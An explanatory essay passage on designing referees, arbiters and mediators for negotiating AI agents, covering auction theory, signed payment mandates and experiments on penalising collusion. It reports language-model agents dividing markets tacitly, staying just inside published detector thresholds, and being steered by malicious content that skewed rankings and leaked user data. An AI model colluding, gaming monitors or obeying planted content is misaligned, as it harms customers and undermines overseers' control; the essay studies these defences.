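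In the hotel example, the referee could get honest reports and every worthwhile deal by charging the traveller the hotel's floor of $910 and paying the hotel the traveller's ceiling of $1,000. Each side's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price it faces, so neither would gain by lying. The referee would have to supply the $90 difference. In the example with values between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the smallest subsidy that works averages 1/6 per meeting, which equals the average gain per meeting from making every worthwhile deal.

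Without a subsidy, an arbiter can get honest reports by refusing some good deals. In the same example, it could ask for true values, approve a trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, and set the price that the shaded offers would have produced. Honest reports would then be an equilibrium, but when the reported values were $1,000 and $910, the arbiter would have to refuse a trade it knew would yield a $90 gain. It would also need to know the range of likely values to set the threshold.

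A simpler method is for the arbiter to fix a price without looking at either report and ask each side to take it or leave it. Neither side then gains by lying. If both sides' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 captures 75% of the possible gains. But the arbiter still needs a way to choose the price, and at $1,020 the traveller's booking would not happen.

The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give one in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. With a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade takes place. But in a hotel room negotiation, each side's price limit seldom has only two possible values.

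This is a weak argument for letting the agents haggle instead, because the same theorem applies to haggling. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the evenly spread case, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with higher total gains than the best equilibrium under the midpoint rule. Someone who wants code to set the price can fairly say that splitting the difference is about as good as a simple rule gets, as long as they don't claim it makes people honest.

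"Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," the paper that proved the theorem, also analyzes a profit-seeking broker who controls the only channel between the two sides. With values between 0 and 1, the broker does best by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This halves the total gains from trade, even before the broker takes its share. A company that runs an arbiter will also want to be paid, but it would have less reason to hold trade back if it charged a flat fee or faced competition than if it were a monopoly that kept the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

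### Auctions and honest bidding

Competition weakens the incentive to lie. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied a market with m traders on each side and found that the gap between a trader's bid and true limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. Cognizant's arbiter uses a different pricing rule, but some of the same pressure applies when a traveller receives three offers, because a hotel that inflates its floor may lose the booking to one that doesn't.

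When several bidders compete for one item, a rule can go further and make honest bidding the best strategy for each of them. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 65. She gains nothing by bidding 70, because she would still pay 65, and if she bids 60 she loses the item and her gain of 25. Bidding above 90 could help her win only if someone else also bid above 90, and she would then pay more than the item is worth to her. Her bid affects only whether she wins, because the price is the highest bid among the others. Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the others do, which makes the auction strategy-proof. This is a stronger property than the equilibria above,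 where a strategy is best only if the other side follows its own equilibrium strategy.

The traveller could run the auction in reverse. If three hotels have floors of $910, $940 and $965, the $910 hotel gets the booking and she pays $940. Each hotel then does best by stating its true floor. But the traveller still has a reason to lie. If the arbiter never charges more than her stated ceiling, she can report a ceiling of $930 and pay that instead of $940. The auction removes the incentive to lie only for the side that competes, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would suggest.

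Sealed bids also have to stay secret until the auction closes. In the auction format that Albayaydh and Zhao wrote for A2A, each bidder commits to a bid by combining it with a random number and computing a hash, a short code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The random number stops rivals from hashing every plausible price until one matches. After the auction closes, the bidder reveals the bid and the random number, and anyone who receives them can recompute the hash to confirm that the bid hasn't changed.

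In this format, the bidder sends the auctioneer both the bid and its hash. Rivals can't see the bid, but the auctioneer can, and an auctioneer who knows that the top bid is 90 could invent another at 89. A bidder can avoid that risk by sending only the hash until bidding closes. In both versions, commitment only prevents a bidder from changing its bid after seeing the others, and doesn't make the bid honest.

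### Do language models bid honestly when honesty pays?

Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with the two Llama models from their bargaining experiment. Each model took part in 30 second-price auctions with three bidders, using the message format and the checker.

| Model | Item went to the right bidder | Winner bid its exact value | Range of winning bids (true value 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |
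| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee does not automatically carry over to language models. That is true because "strategy-proof" means only that honesty is always a best choice, and a weak model can fail to find that choice. Llama 3.1's errors were small on average, with a mean bid about 1 point below the true value. They did no visible harm because the design put the nearest rival's value at only 65, so looking only at who won would not have revealed the difference between the models. A bid of 75 would have lost a worthwhile purchase to a rival at 80, and a bid of 100 would have won at a loss against a rival at 95.

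The test is small, and its designers were testing their own format. In a first run, the scoring program read the wrong number from Scout's replies, which made Scout look less truthful than it was.

Still, the result favours not letting models choose the bids. If a traveller values a room at $1,000 and the rule rewards honesty, she gains nothing from using a model that might bid $1,100. In Cognizant's design, a conventional program fills in the seller's bid, so this error can't occur. If bids were supplied this way under a second-price rule, bidders would have both a reason to be honest and software that reliably submits their honest bids.

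### Signed mandates

An arbiter also has to verify that a mandate is genuine. The hotel needs evidence that the traveller authorised the purchase, and she needs protection against an agent that inflates her ceiling. The most developed standard for this is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 and revised in April 2026. The revised specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

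Each comes in an open and a closed form. Suppose that the traveller wants her agent to book while she is asleep:

1. Her agent drafts open mandates that set out her conditions, such as a room in Santa Cruz at Christmas for no more than $1,000. The drafts also name the cryptographic key that the agent will use to sign.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows her the conditions and obtains her approval. The open mandates are now signed and carry her authority.
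3. The agent finds a room at $955, and the hotel signs the details of the sale.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that sale. Both contain a hash of the details that the hotel signed, so nobody can attach them to a different booking.
5. The hotel checks the booking against the open checkout mandate, and a payment company checks the payment against the open payment mandate. If the price were $1,050, the payment company would have to refuse and return an error.

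If the traveller is present, she approves the final booking herself and the open forms are unnecessary. Whether or not she is present, the specification requires deterministic code to do the checks, even at a company that otherwise uses language models, so the spending limit is a hard rule. The limit can also stay private, because payment conditions go to the payment companies and not to the hotel. But the specification lets one company play several roles, so a booking platform that also handles the payment might see the limit.

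AP2 doesn't set the price or cover negotiation. An agent that let the hotel talk it up to $999 would still produce valid mandates. An arbiter could use a signed mandate as input, but on its own the mandate only limits the damage.

The two designs also differ in who writes the mandate. In Cognizant's, agents have no part in writing it, whereas in AP2 the shopping agent drafts it and the user checks the draft. AP2's approach is easier to use, since few people want to write machine-readable conditions, but it relies on the traveller to notice if the draft leaves out her request for free cancellation.

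Independent researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit have tested AP2. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them high-risk in at least one way of deploying it. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with countermeasures, and none of the attacks required forging a signature. They conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has already manipulated the information the agent relied on. They also review research on the first version, including a study in which malicious content skewed a shopping agent's rankings and exposed user data even though the mandates were signed.

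No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so the researchers built their own. Their demonstrations show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they would happen to real shoppers. The weakness they found applies to any design in which agents search freely and strict code makes the final commitment. For example, an arbiter can set a room's price at the correct midpoint after a misleading description has steered the traveller's agent to the wrong hotel.

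### Evidence on the arbiter

There is much less evidence about Cognizant's arbiter. Cognizant's September article works through the Santa Cruz example and gives no results from repeated trials. The November demonstration adds a fictional hotel, the Seabreeze Inn, and shows one request that ends in an agreement and another, for different dates at a lower maximum price, that does not. Neither article reports an evaluation by anyone outside the company.

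Cognizant calls the arbiter "a minimum viable implementation", and it has invited outside developers to build on the code through a competition with $13,000 in prizes. A trial could measure how far real buyers and sellers misstate their limits, how many good deals they lose as a result, and whether travellers read an offer before they approve it. A trial is hardly needed to check the arithmetic, since anyone can verify that the midpoint of $910 and $1,000 is $955.

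## The case for penalties instead of prohibitions

Suppose Santa Cruz has two hotels. One stops competing for Christmas guests and the other for summer guests, so each can charge more in the season it keeps. No rule about messages prevents this, because a hotel may legally decline to bid. An arbiter doesn't prevent it either, because it calculates the midpoint as usual from the remaining hotel's floor, which that hotel can now safely raise.

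The harm here is a pattern of bids that the hotels don't make, and it takes months to appear. A referee can't produce the missing bids by blocking others. People who favour penalties therefore want the referee to look for such patterns in the market's results and fine the firms enough to make them unprofitable.

Penalties also suit cases where the evidence is uncertain. A hotel that offers no rooms over Christmas might look suspicious when it is only replacing its roof. If the referee's suspicion is wrong, starting with a warning does little damage, whereas blocking moves can stop legitimate business at once.

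Supporters say the main strength of penalties is that they require very few assumptions about the agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, point out that a rule in a prompt forbids something without setting a penalty for doing it. An agent that sees profit in breaking the rule will therefore comply only if its training has made it want to. A penalty gives even a purely selfish agent a reason to comply.

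Blocking works against some patterns. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) found that a veto over prices in a pricing game brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it.

### Market division without an agreement

The best-known example of language models dividing a market comes from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms each make two goods, A and B. The firms choose how much to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output Q rises:

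price = 100 − Q/2.

In the main version, one firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. A separate language model runs each firm for 50 rounds but isn't told how many there will be. It is given the results of the last 15 rounds and can leave notes for itself. The two models can't communicate, and each is instructed to maximise long-run profit.

Economists call this Cournot competition. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost good and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

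A firm could cheat on this arrangement. By making 20 units of its rival's good, it would earn an extra $200 that round, but the rival could retaliate in the next. Lin and colleagues report that firms which had left a market did not return, and they take this as a sign that the models expected retaliation. (One Claude agent's notes do consider going back in.)

In one run with GPT-4.1, one of six models that Lin and colleagues compared, the firms divided the goods completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Many of the six models could divide the market, but only a few held back output at consumers' expense, so dividing a market doesn't necessarily harm customers, even in this simple game.

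### How the referee works

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a referee for this game. (The framework paper by Pierucci and colleagues, which sets out the theory, has the same short title.) Before the firms make any decisions, the referee publishes a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists every standing a firm can have, every permitted change between standings, the evidence that leads to each change and the size of each penalty. The manifest stays fixed for the whole run, and outsiders can use a digital fingerprint and a permanent log to check which rules applied.

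Each rule in the manifest has six parts, following a scheme that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for studying human institutions. One of the rules works like this:

- who it covers: any firm in the market
- its force: obligation
- the required conduct: choosing independently
- what the choice concerns: how much of each good to make
- the condition that triggers it: evidence of collusion in the public results
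- the "or else": the firm moves from good standing to a warning.

Two programs apply the rules. The detector, which the researchers call the Oracle, is ordinary code with no language model. It reads the public results of past rounds and looks for four signs:

- The firms change their output sharply in the same direction at the same time.
- Their outputs stay unusually close together for several rounds.
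- One firm has most of the sales of a good.
- A firm puts most of its output into one good.

If the evidence passes a threshold, the detector opens a case, and the decision procedure in the manifest selects a penalty. Before carrying it out, the enforcer, or Controller, checks that the manifest permits that penalty for a firm in that position and that any waiting period has ended. The enforcer can't invent a punishment or skip a step because a firm seems especially guilty.

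| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record, or credits |
| Suspended | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as 5 rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, which lose their value over time. The referee gives no relief while a good's concentration is above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 means that the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 means that one firm sells everything. The relief is meant to give a punished firm something to gain by stopping, because it might otherwise do better to hide its conduct.

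Pierucci and colleagues also describe a simpler design with only two standings, active and suspended. It needs about three settings, whereas a ladder with warnings and fines needs eighteen or more. But a small pricing oddity could bring the same punishment as a blatant cartel. A cautious firm might avoid legitimate competition for fear of suspension, while an aggressive one might break the rules anyway and accept an occasional suspension.

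Another argument for penalties is that rules are easier to check than agents. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, but only one rulebook to verify. This is persuasive for questions such as whether the manifest contains a dead end. It is less persuasive for whether the penalties are large enough, because that depends on how much the agents can gain by colluding and how often the detector catches them.

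### When a penalty deters

A penalty should deter collusion if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction within the monitoring period, and S is the expected cost of the sanction to the firm, including any profit lost to suspension.

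Suppose each hotel earns $1,000 a week by competing and $1,300 by dividing the year with its rival, so Δπ is $300. If the referee has a 25% chance of sanctioning them each week, the sanction must be at least $1,200 to cancel out the extra profit, since 0.25 × $1,200 = $300. With a $900 sanction, the expected loss would be only $225, so colluding would still pay $75 a week more than competing. The referee could remove this incentive by raising the sanction to $1,200 or the chance of a sanction to one in three.

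The gain and the probability have to cover the same period. As written, the condition uses the gain from one round, but its probability covers a monitoring period that may last several rounds. If the hotels can collude for four weeks before facing that 25% chance, each gains $1,200 and the sanction has to cost $4,800. Using the gain from only one round would set the fine far too low.

A rough calculation based on Lin and colleagues' market suggests that the fines in the manifest can deter a calculating firm, as long as the detector is reasonably reliable. Dividing the goods perfectly raises a firm's profit by $356 a round, from $1,444 to $1,800. The lowest fine takes 35% of the $1,800, or $630, so it would cancel the gain if it applied in at least 56% of rounds. The highest fine takes the full $1,800, so it would need to apply in only about 20% of rounds.

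The effect of a fine also depends on how it is calculated. In the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra (2026) drew on this model in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. When DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in a pricing game were charged expected damages of this kind, prices came close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt reduced the excess but did not eliminate it, and adding another seller worked best. The fines in the manifest are similar because they grow with a firm's profit, but they also take profit the firm earned honestly.

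### The experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, the models also had a prompt rule against coordinating output, leaving a good to a rival or restricting production to raise prices. The rule warned that their decisions might be monitored but named no penalty. In the third, the referee was active, and each firm received a notice every round with its standing, any fines and advice on how to recover.

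The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) based on how far two measures exceeded their values in the competitive equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two goods divided by its average output, which gives 0 if it makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one good. A run counts as severe, for example, if a firm's specialisation is more than 2.5 times the competitive value.

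| Pairing | No rules | Prompt rule | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

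Half of the runs without rules were severe. The prompt rule reduced this to 44.4%, and the referee reduced it to 5.6%. The average score fell in all six pairings under the referee. Runs with the same models aren't fully independent, so another test treated each pairing as a single observation. It gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this two-sided test with six pairings.

The prompt rule seems to have helped when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but the average score for GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average comes from only 15 runs, with a spread of about one point between runs, so that rise could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the prompt rule had no dependable benefit.

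Prompt rules may still work better in other settings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices in a pricing game. It adds that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify that they did.

The comparison also favoured the referee in one respect, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had tuned it to this particular game, while the prompt rule was a single fixed text. Before the main experiment, they tried several sets of penalties and kept one that reduced severe market division. They then fixed that set and collected new runs, which guards against picking a lucky result.

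### What the score measures

The experiment's main weakness is that its score consists of concentration and specialisation, the same two things the referee punishes firms for. A firm that spreads its output to avoid fines will score better whether or not its customers benefit.

Output figures from an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' experiment, which used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, suggest that this matters. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the firms in that version often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this in mirror image, each good sells for 100 − 85/2 = $57.50, which is below the competitive price of $63.33. Each firm earns about $1,438, slightly less than it would by competing. The customers are better off and the firms have gained nothing, but the run would count as severe collusion because specialisation is more than three times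 its competitive value.

Firms in this game may also specialise for an innocent reason, because each makes one of the goods for $10 less than its rival. The score partly accounts for this by comparing firms with the competitive equilibrium, where they already specialise to some extent. But a referee that pushes firms to diversify may push them to make goods that their rival could make for less.

The profit figures are another reason for doubt. In the runs without rules, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Two competing firms in Lin and colleagues' market would together earn $2,889 a round, so this is about 28 rounds of competitive profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' did, the supposed colluders earned little more than half of what competitors would have. Even at 30 rounds, they would have earned slightly less than competitors. The paper reports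 a "profit excess" of 26.63 for these runs, but that is exactly the figure one gets by comparing the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round.

Total profit fell to $66,815 with the referee, but fines account for some of the fall, so it isn't evidence of lower prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report prices or consumer surplus, either of which would show much more directly whether the referee helped customers. The simulation must already produce the prices. The experiment is good evidence that a referee can change how firms divide their output, but weak evidence that it prevents harm.

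*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how the agents would react if one of them stopped cooperating. Two sellers might both charge a high price because each expects the other to punish a price cut, or because neither has thought of cutting. A detector that uses only outcomes, such as past prices, can't distinguish these two cases.

Publishing the rules creates a further risk, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just inside it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite gaming. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends in one of its controls that trigger conditions be hidden from participants for this reason. Hiding them would remove much of the manifest's appeal, since a firm couldn't check that a fine was correct. The notices in the experiment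 named the kinds of conduct under review but not the thresholds, so the experiment didn't test agents that study the manifest for gaps.

### Correction more than deterrence

The referee acted in 81 of the 90 runs, far more than it would have if the penalties had deterred the firms in the way the formula describes. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run, and suspended firms 12 times. In the runs where it acted, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The firms seem to have started dividing the market despite the threat of penalties and changed course after the referee responded.

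That still has value, since a market that goes wrong for a few rounds is better than one that stays wrong. But the referee is less useful against a harm that is serious the first time it happens. Some firms also didn't change course. With the referee in force, 24.4% of runs still ended with strong or severe scores, down from 71.1% without rules. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines and faced the maximum rate, but had made no progress towards recovery.

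The referee might have done better if it had been stricter. It refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious conduct had not lasted long enough. The designers chose this caution because they preferred penalties they could reverse, and a stricter referee would also punish more innocent firms.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of each firm's clean rounds, so firms under the referee received new, specific advice every round, while those with the prompt rule got the same text each time. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. If the notices caused most of the improvement, the result would be an argument for better feedback and a weaker one for penalties.

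Financial incentives may not be the only thing that sustains collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between language models continued after the researchers removed the incentive for it, and stopped when they wiped the agents' memory of their dealings.

### From rival sellers to a buyer and a seller

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested two competitors, and they name negotiation as a subject for future work. Their referee relies on features of the market that the traveller's booking lacks. Everyone in the game can see how much each firm produced, whereas offers between the traveller and the hotel are private. The firms also meet again every round. A hotel that expects thousands of bookings has reason to fear a suspension, but a traveller who books one trip doesn't, so the referee would need a deposit or some other leverage over her.

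*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* studies a setting closer to bargaining. It adapted this referee as one of eight conditions in a barter market with 18 agents, where a trader can take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Letting traders hand a trade to a mediator worked best as the researchers added hostile traders. A supporter of hard rules would expect this, because the theft happens in a single trade and a mediator can prevent it without waiting for a pattern.

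The case for penalties is stronger when each instance of the conduct looks innocent on its own. Suppose the hotel's agent tells a traveller that another guest is about to book. The claim may be true, so no referee could safely block it. But if the agent makes the same claim in 90 of its next 100 negotiations and a rival booking follows in only five, the claim is almost certainly a sales tactic. Ordinary code could detect this pattern if the message format had a field for such claims and the referee could see the hotel's bookings. If the agent made the claim in free text, the code would first need some way to recognise it. Travellers who had already overpaid would get nothing back unless the manifest also provided for refunds.

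## The case for a referee that judges

A hotel's agent can hint at a rival guest without mentioning one, for example by writing that sea-facing rooms go quickly in December or that it would hate the traveller to be disappointed. Code that searches for particular phrases will miss most of these hints. People who favour an AI judge therefore argue that the referee has to understand ordinary language if the agents bargain in it.

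The argument also covers the terms of the deal. Suppose the hotel promises a quiet room and gives the traveller one above the loading bay. No rulebook defines "quiet", but the hotel has clearly broken its promise. Human contracts use words like "reasonable" and "prompt", and the parties rely on a judge or an arbitrator to apply those words if they disagree. A referee with the same discretion could also approve the late-checkout deal that a rigid message format has no field for.

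### A mediator that plays for both sides

In the 2000s Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel used game theory to analyse a trusted go-between, or mediator, that can't force anyone to use it. A player may delegate its move to the mediator, which then plays for that player according to a policy it has announced in advance. The policy can depend on who else has delegated.

Suppose the traveller and the hotel have agreed on $955, and each has to act without knowing what the other will do. There is no deposit, no court and no reputation to protect. If she pays and the hotel provides the room, each gains $45. If she pays and gets no room, she loses $955 and the hotel gains it. If she gets the room without paying, she gains the $1,000 it is worth to her and the hotel loses its $910. Each is therefore better off breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so she doesn't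 pay, the hotel withholds the room, and neither gains anything.

The example now includes a mediator. If both sides delegate to it, it pays the money and provides the room. If only one side delegates, it holds back that side's contribution. The table gives the traveller's gain first and the hotel's second.

| | Hotel provides room | Hotel withholds room | Hotel delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller pays | $45, $45 | −$955, $955 | −$955, $955 |
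| Traveller doesn't pay | $1,000, −$910 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Traveller delegates | $1,000, −$910 | $0, $0 | $45, $45 |

Delegating to the mediator never leaves the traveller worse off than her other options, and it is strictly best when the hotel delegates too. The same is true for the hotel, so both can delegate voluntarily and gain $45 each. Both sides holding out is still an equilibrium, but neither would lose anything by delegating instead.

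This mediator needs no judgment, since its policy fits in two lines of code, but the policy can't be applied without knowing whether the hotel has provided the room. If the parties dispute whether a room above a loading bay counts as the quiet one the hotel promised, somebody has to read the promise and decide.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Tennenholtz has since applied mediators to AI agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2025 position paper revised in May 2026, Madmon and Tennenholtz study the stage before negotiation, when each principal chooses a model, a prompt and tools for its agent. They treat this choice as a game in its own right because how well one agent does depends on which agent the other side sends.

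In their first example, two companies bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which shifts bargaining power in its favor. Each company does best with a cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also does best using the tool, so each ends up with a payoff of 3.90. If both had used strong models without the tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

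A platform acting as mediator could ban the tool. The companies would still choose cheap models, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85, for a total of 8.47, the highest available. The second company would be slightly worse off than without the mediator, so it would have a reason to vote against one. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can create losers and suggest requiring that it leave nobody worse off.

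Another mediator works by promising money. Suppose one company prefers its agent to negotiate in free-form language and the other prefers structured messages. They get 5 and 3 respectively if both use free-form language, 3 and 5 if both use structured messages, and −2 each if their formats don't match. The platform promises a bonus worth 8 to a company that uses free-form language when the other does not. Free-form language is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform never pays. If that seems unfair to the second company, the platform can instead toss a coin to choose which format to recommend to both. Each company then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

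Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to GLEE, an existing benchmark of economic games. They used its average bargaining results for 13 language models to work out which models two self-interested principals would choose. Without intervention, one would pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both to a list of Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for principals who both follow the advice, would raise it by about 30%, but someone would have to fund the vouchers, which would cost about a tenth of their original combined payoff.

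These figures are calculations from a table of past results, for models that developers have since replaced. Nobody ran a market with a mediator. The restriction helps only if the platform first removes one weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from the permitted list. If that model stays available, the principals could settle on it and do worse than with no restriction. A platform would need to know the whole table of payoffs to predict this, and it may also have commercial reasons to prefer one company's models.

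The paper supports an AI judge only indirectly. It makes a good case that an outsider can improve on what two self-interested parties would choose, but that outsider never has to read a negotiation, and ordinary code can administer the bans, bonuses and coin tosses.

### Telling a language model both secrets

A better reason to use a language model is that it could work with private information. The traveller and the hotel could each tell the same model, in confidence, what they would accept and why. It would report only whether a deal was possible and, if so, on what terms. If no deal was possible, it would delete everything, and neither side would learn how close they had come.

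A language model is unnecessary if the secrets are just two prices. An arbiter can compare $1,000 with $910, and cryptographic methods can do so without anyone seeing both numbers. But people's limits often come with conditions. Suppose the traveller will pay $1,000 only if she can cancel at short notice, because her mother is ill. The hotel refuses late cancellations on its sea-facing rooms because a wedding party is waiting for them, but it would allow them on a garden room. A model that hears both explanations could propose the garden room without either side having to tell the other about the illness or the wedding.

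This doesn't make anyone honest, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies here too. Like Cognizant's arbiter, the mediator would have to limit repeated requests, since nine yes-or-no answers could narrow a $400 range for the hotel's floor to less than a dollar.

The referee would also have to keep two secrets, and agents already struggle to keep one. Ordinary code could help by blocking any output that isn't in the agreed form. Technical proof of which program ran could assure both sides that nobody had swapped the model or its instructions, but it couldn't show that the model had reasoned well about the garden room.

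### A marketplace with a judicial branch

*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that includes an AI judge and was run on a private 5G network. In the demonstration, three customers, each with an agent, share the capacity of one mobile cell. One streams video to an airport lounge, another controls factory robots, and the third collects data from cheap sensors. An optimisation program first calculates three ways of dividing the capacity that meet everyone's minimum requirements. The agents then argue over which to adopt, and a mediator agent recommends one.

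The "judicial branch" contains a language model that compares each message and draft agreement with a library of abusive language, collusion patterns and tactics for grabbing more capacity than a customer needs. The branch lets harmless messages through, warns agents that send borderline ones, and fines agents that send malicious ones. A fine temporarily reduces the agent's influence. Agents that contribute constructively earn credits that increase their bargaining power.

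Ordinary code does some of the judging too. It gives each agent a trust score, and more than two-thirds of the score depends on whether the figures the agent cites are within 15% of the true ones. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues avoided a language model here so that people could audit every part of the score.

They tested the AI judge on agents with assigned personalities, some of them "toxic". The harder test mixed toxic agents with merely disagreeable ones.

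| Other agents in the test | Toxic messages caught | Other messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 249 of 270 | 1 of 180 |
| Disagreeable | 230 of 270 | 12 of 180 |

Warnings also had an effect. In the final rounds, toxic agents that were warned were about 20% closer to the group's emerging consensus than those that were not. The judge slowed the talks by no more than 0.4 seconds at the median.

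The tests did not measure how well the judge detects collusion or capacity-grabbing, and toxicity is a poor stand-in for either offence. For example, if three hotels' agents collude to stop discounting, they have every reason to be polite. Other researchers have put an AI overseer in a simulated double auction to look for collusion. The tests also covered only warnings, not fines or credits.

The effect of the warnings is also less clearly good when the principals want opposite things. The test treats distance from the consensus as a fault, but a traveller's agent that refuses to pay $999 is far from the consensus if everyone else in the conversation accepts that price. A warning that made the agent more agreeable would cost its principal money.

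Chatzistefanidis and colleagues tested a small language model on 50 questions about American radio-frequency rules. It answered 8% correctly from memory and 100% when software first retrieved the relevant passages. On questions about the current state of the network, the best of four models averaged only 3.6 points out of 5. The two tests used different models and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that looking up a rule is easier for an AI judge than establishing the facts, and many disputes between a guest and a hotel are about the facts.

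### Judges that share the agents' blind spots

The main objection to an AI judge is that it reads what the parties write. A hotel's agent that can deceive the traveller's agent about a rival guest may be able to deceive the judge too, and a planted instruction might work on either of them. If the judge runs on the same model as the agents, it may also miss whatever they miss.

*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on shared oversights. It describes a team of AI sales agents that tries to win a meeting with a simulated executive at a crypto fund. A language model writes the executive's replies, but fixed text patterns determine whether a message succeeds. Three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro each draft a message and vote for the best. The same model then judges the winning draft against the vendor's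 written rules, and code checks that the draft contains a question mark.

Nakatsu and Wang ran six versions of the system five times each. In three versions, the executive insisted that the agents follow a link and sign a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade, so the conversation got stuck. One version stopped there. Another wiped the agents' record of the conversation and sent a message the designers had written in advance. The third also wiped the record but had the model write the message. The AI judge reviewed each draft, and code then checked it for a set of required phrases.

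The judge approved four of the five drafts, but the code rejected all five. The software sent the designers' message instead, so both versions that tried to recover won the meeting in all five runs, while the version that stopped never won it.

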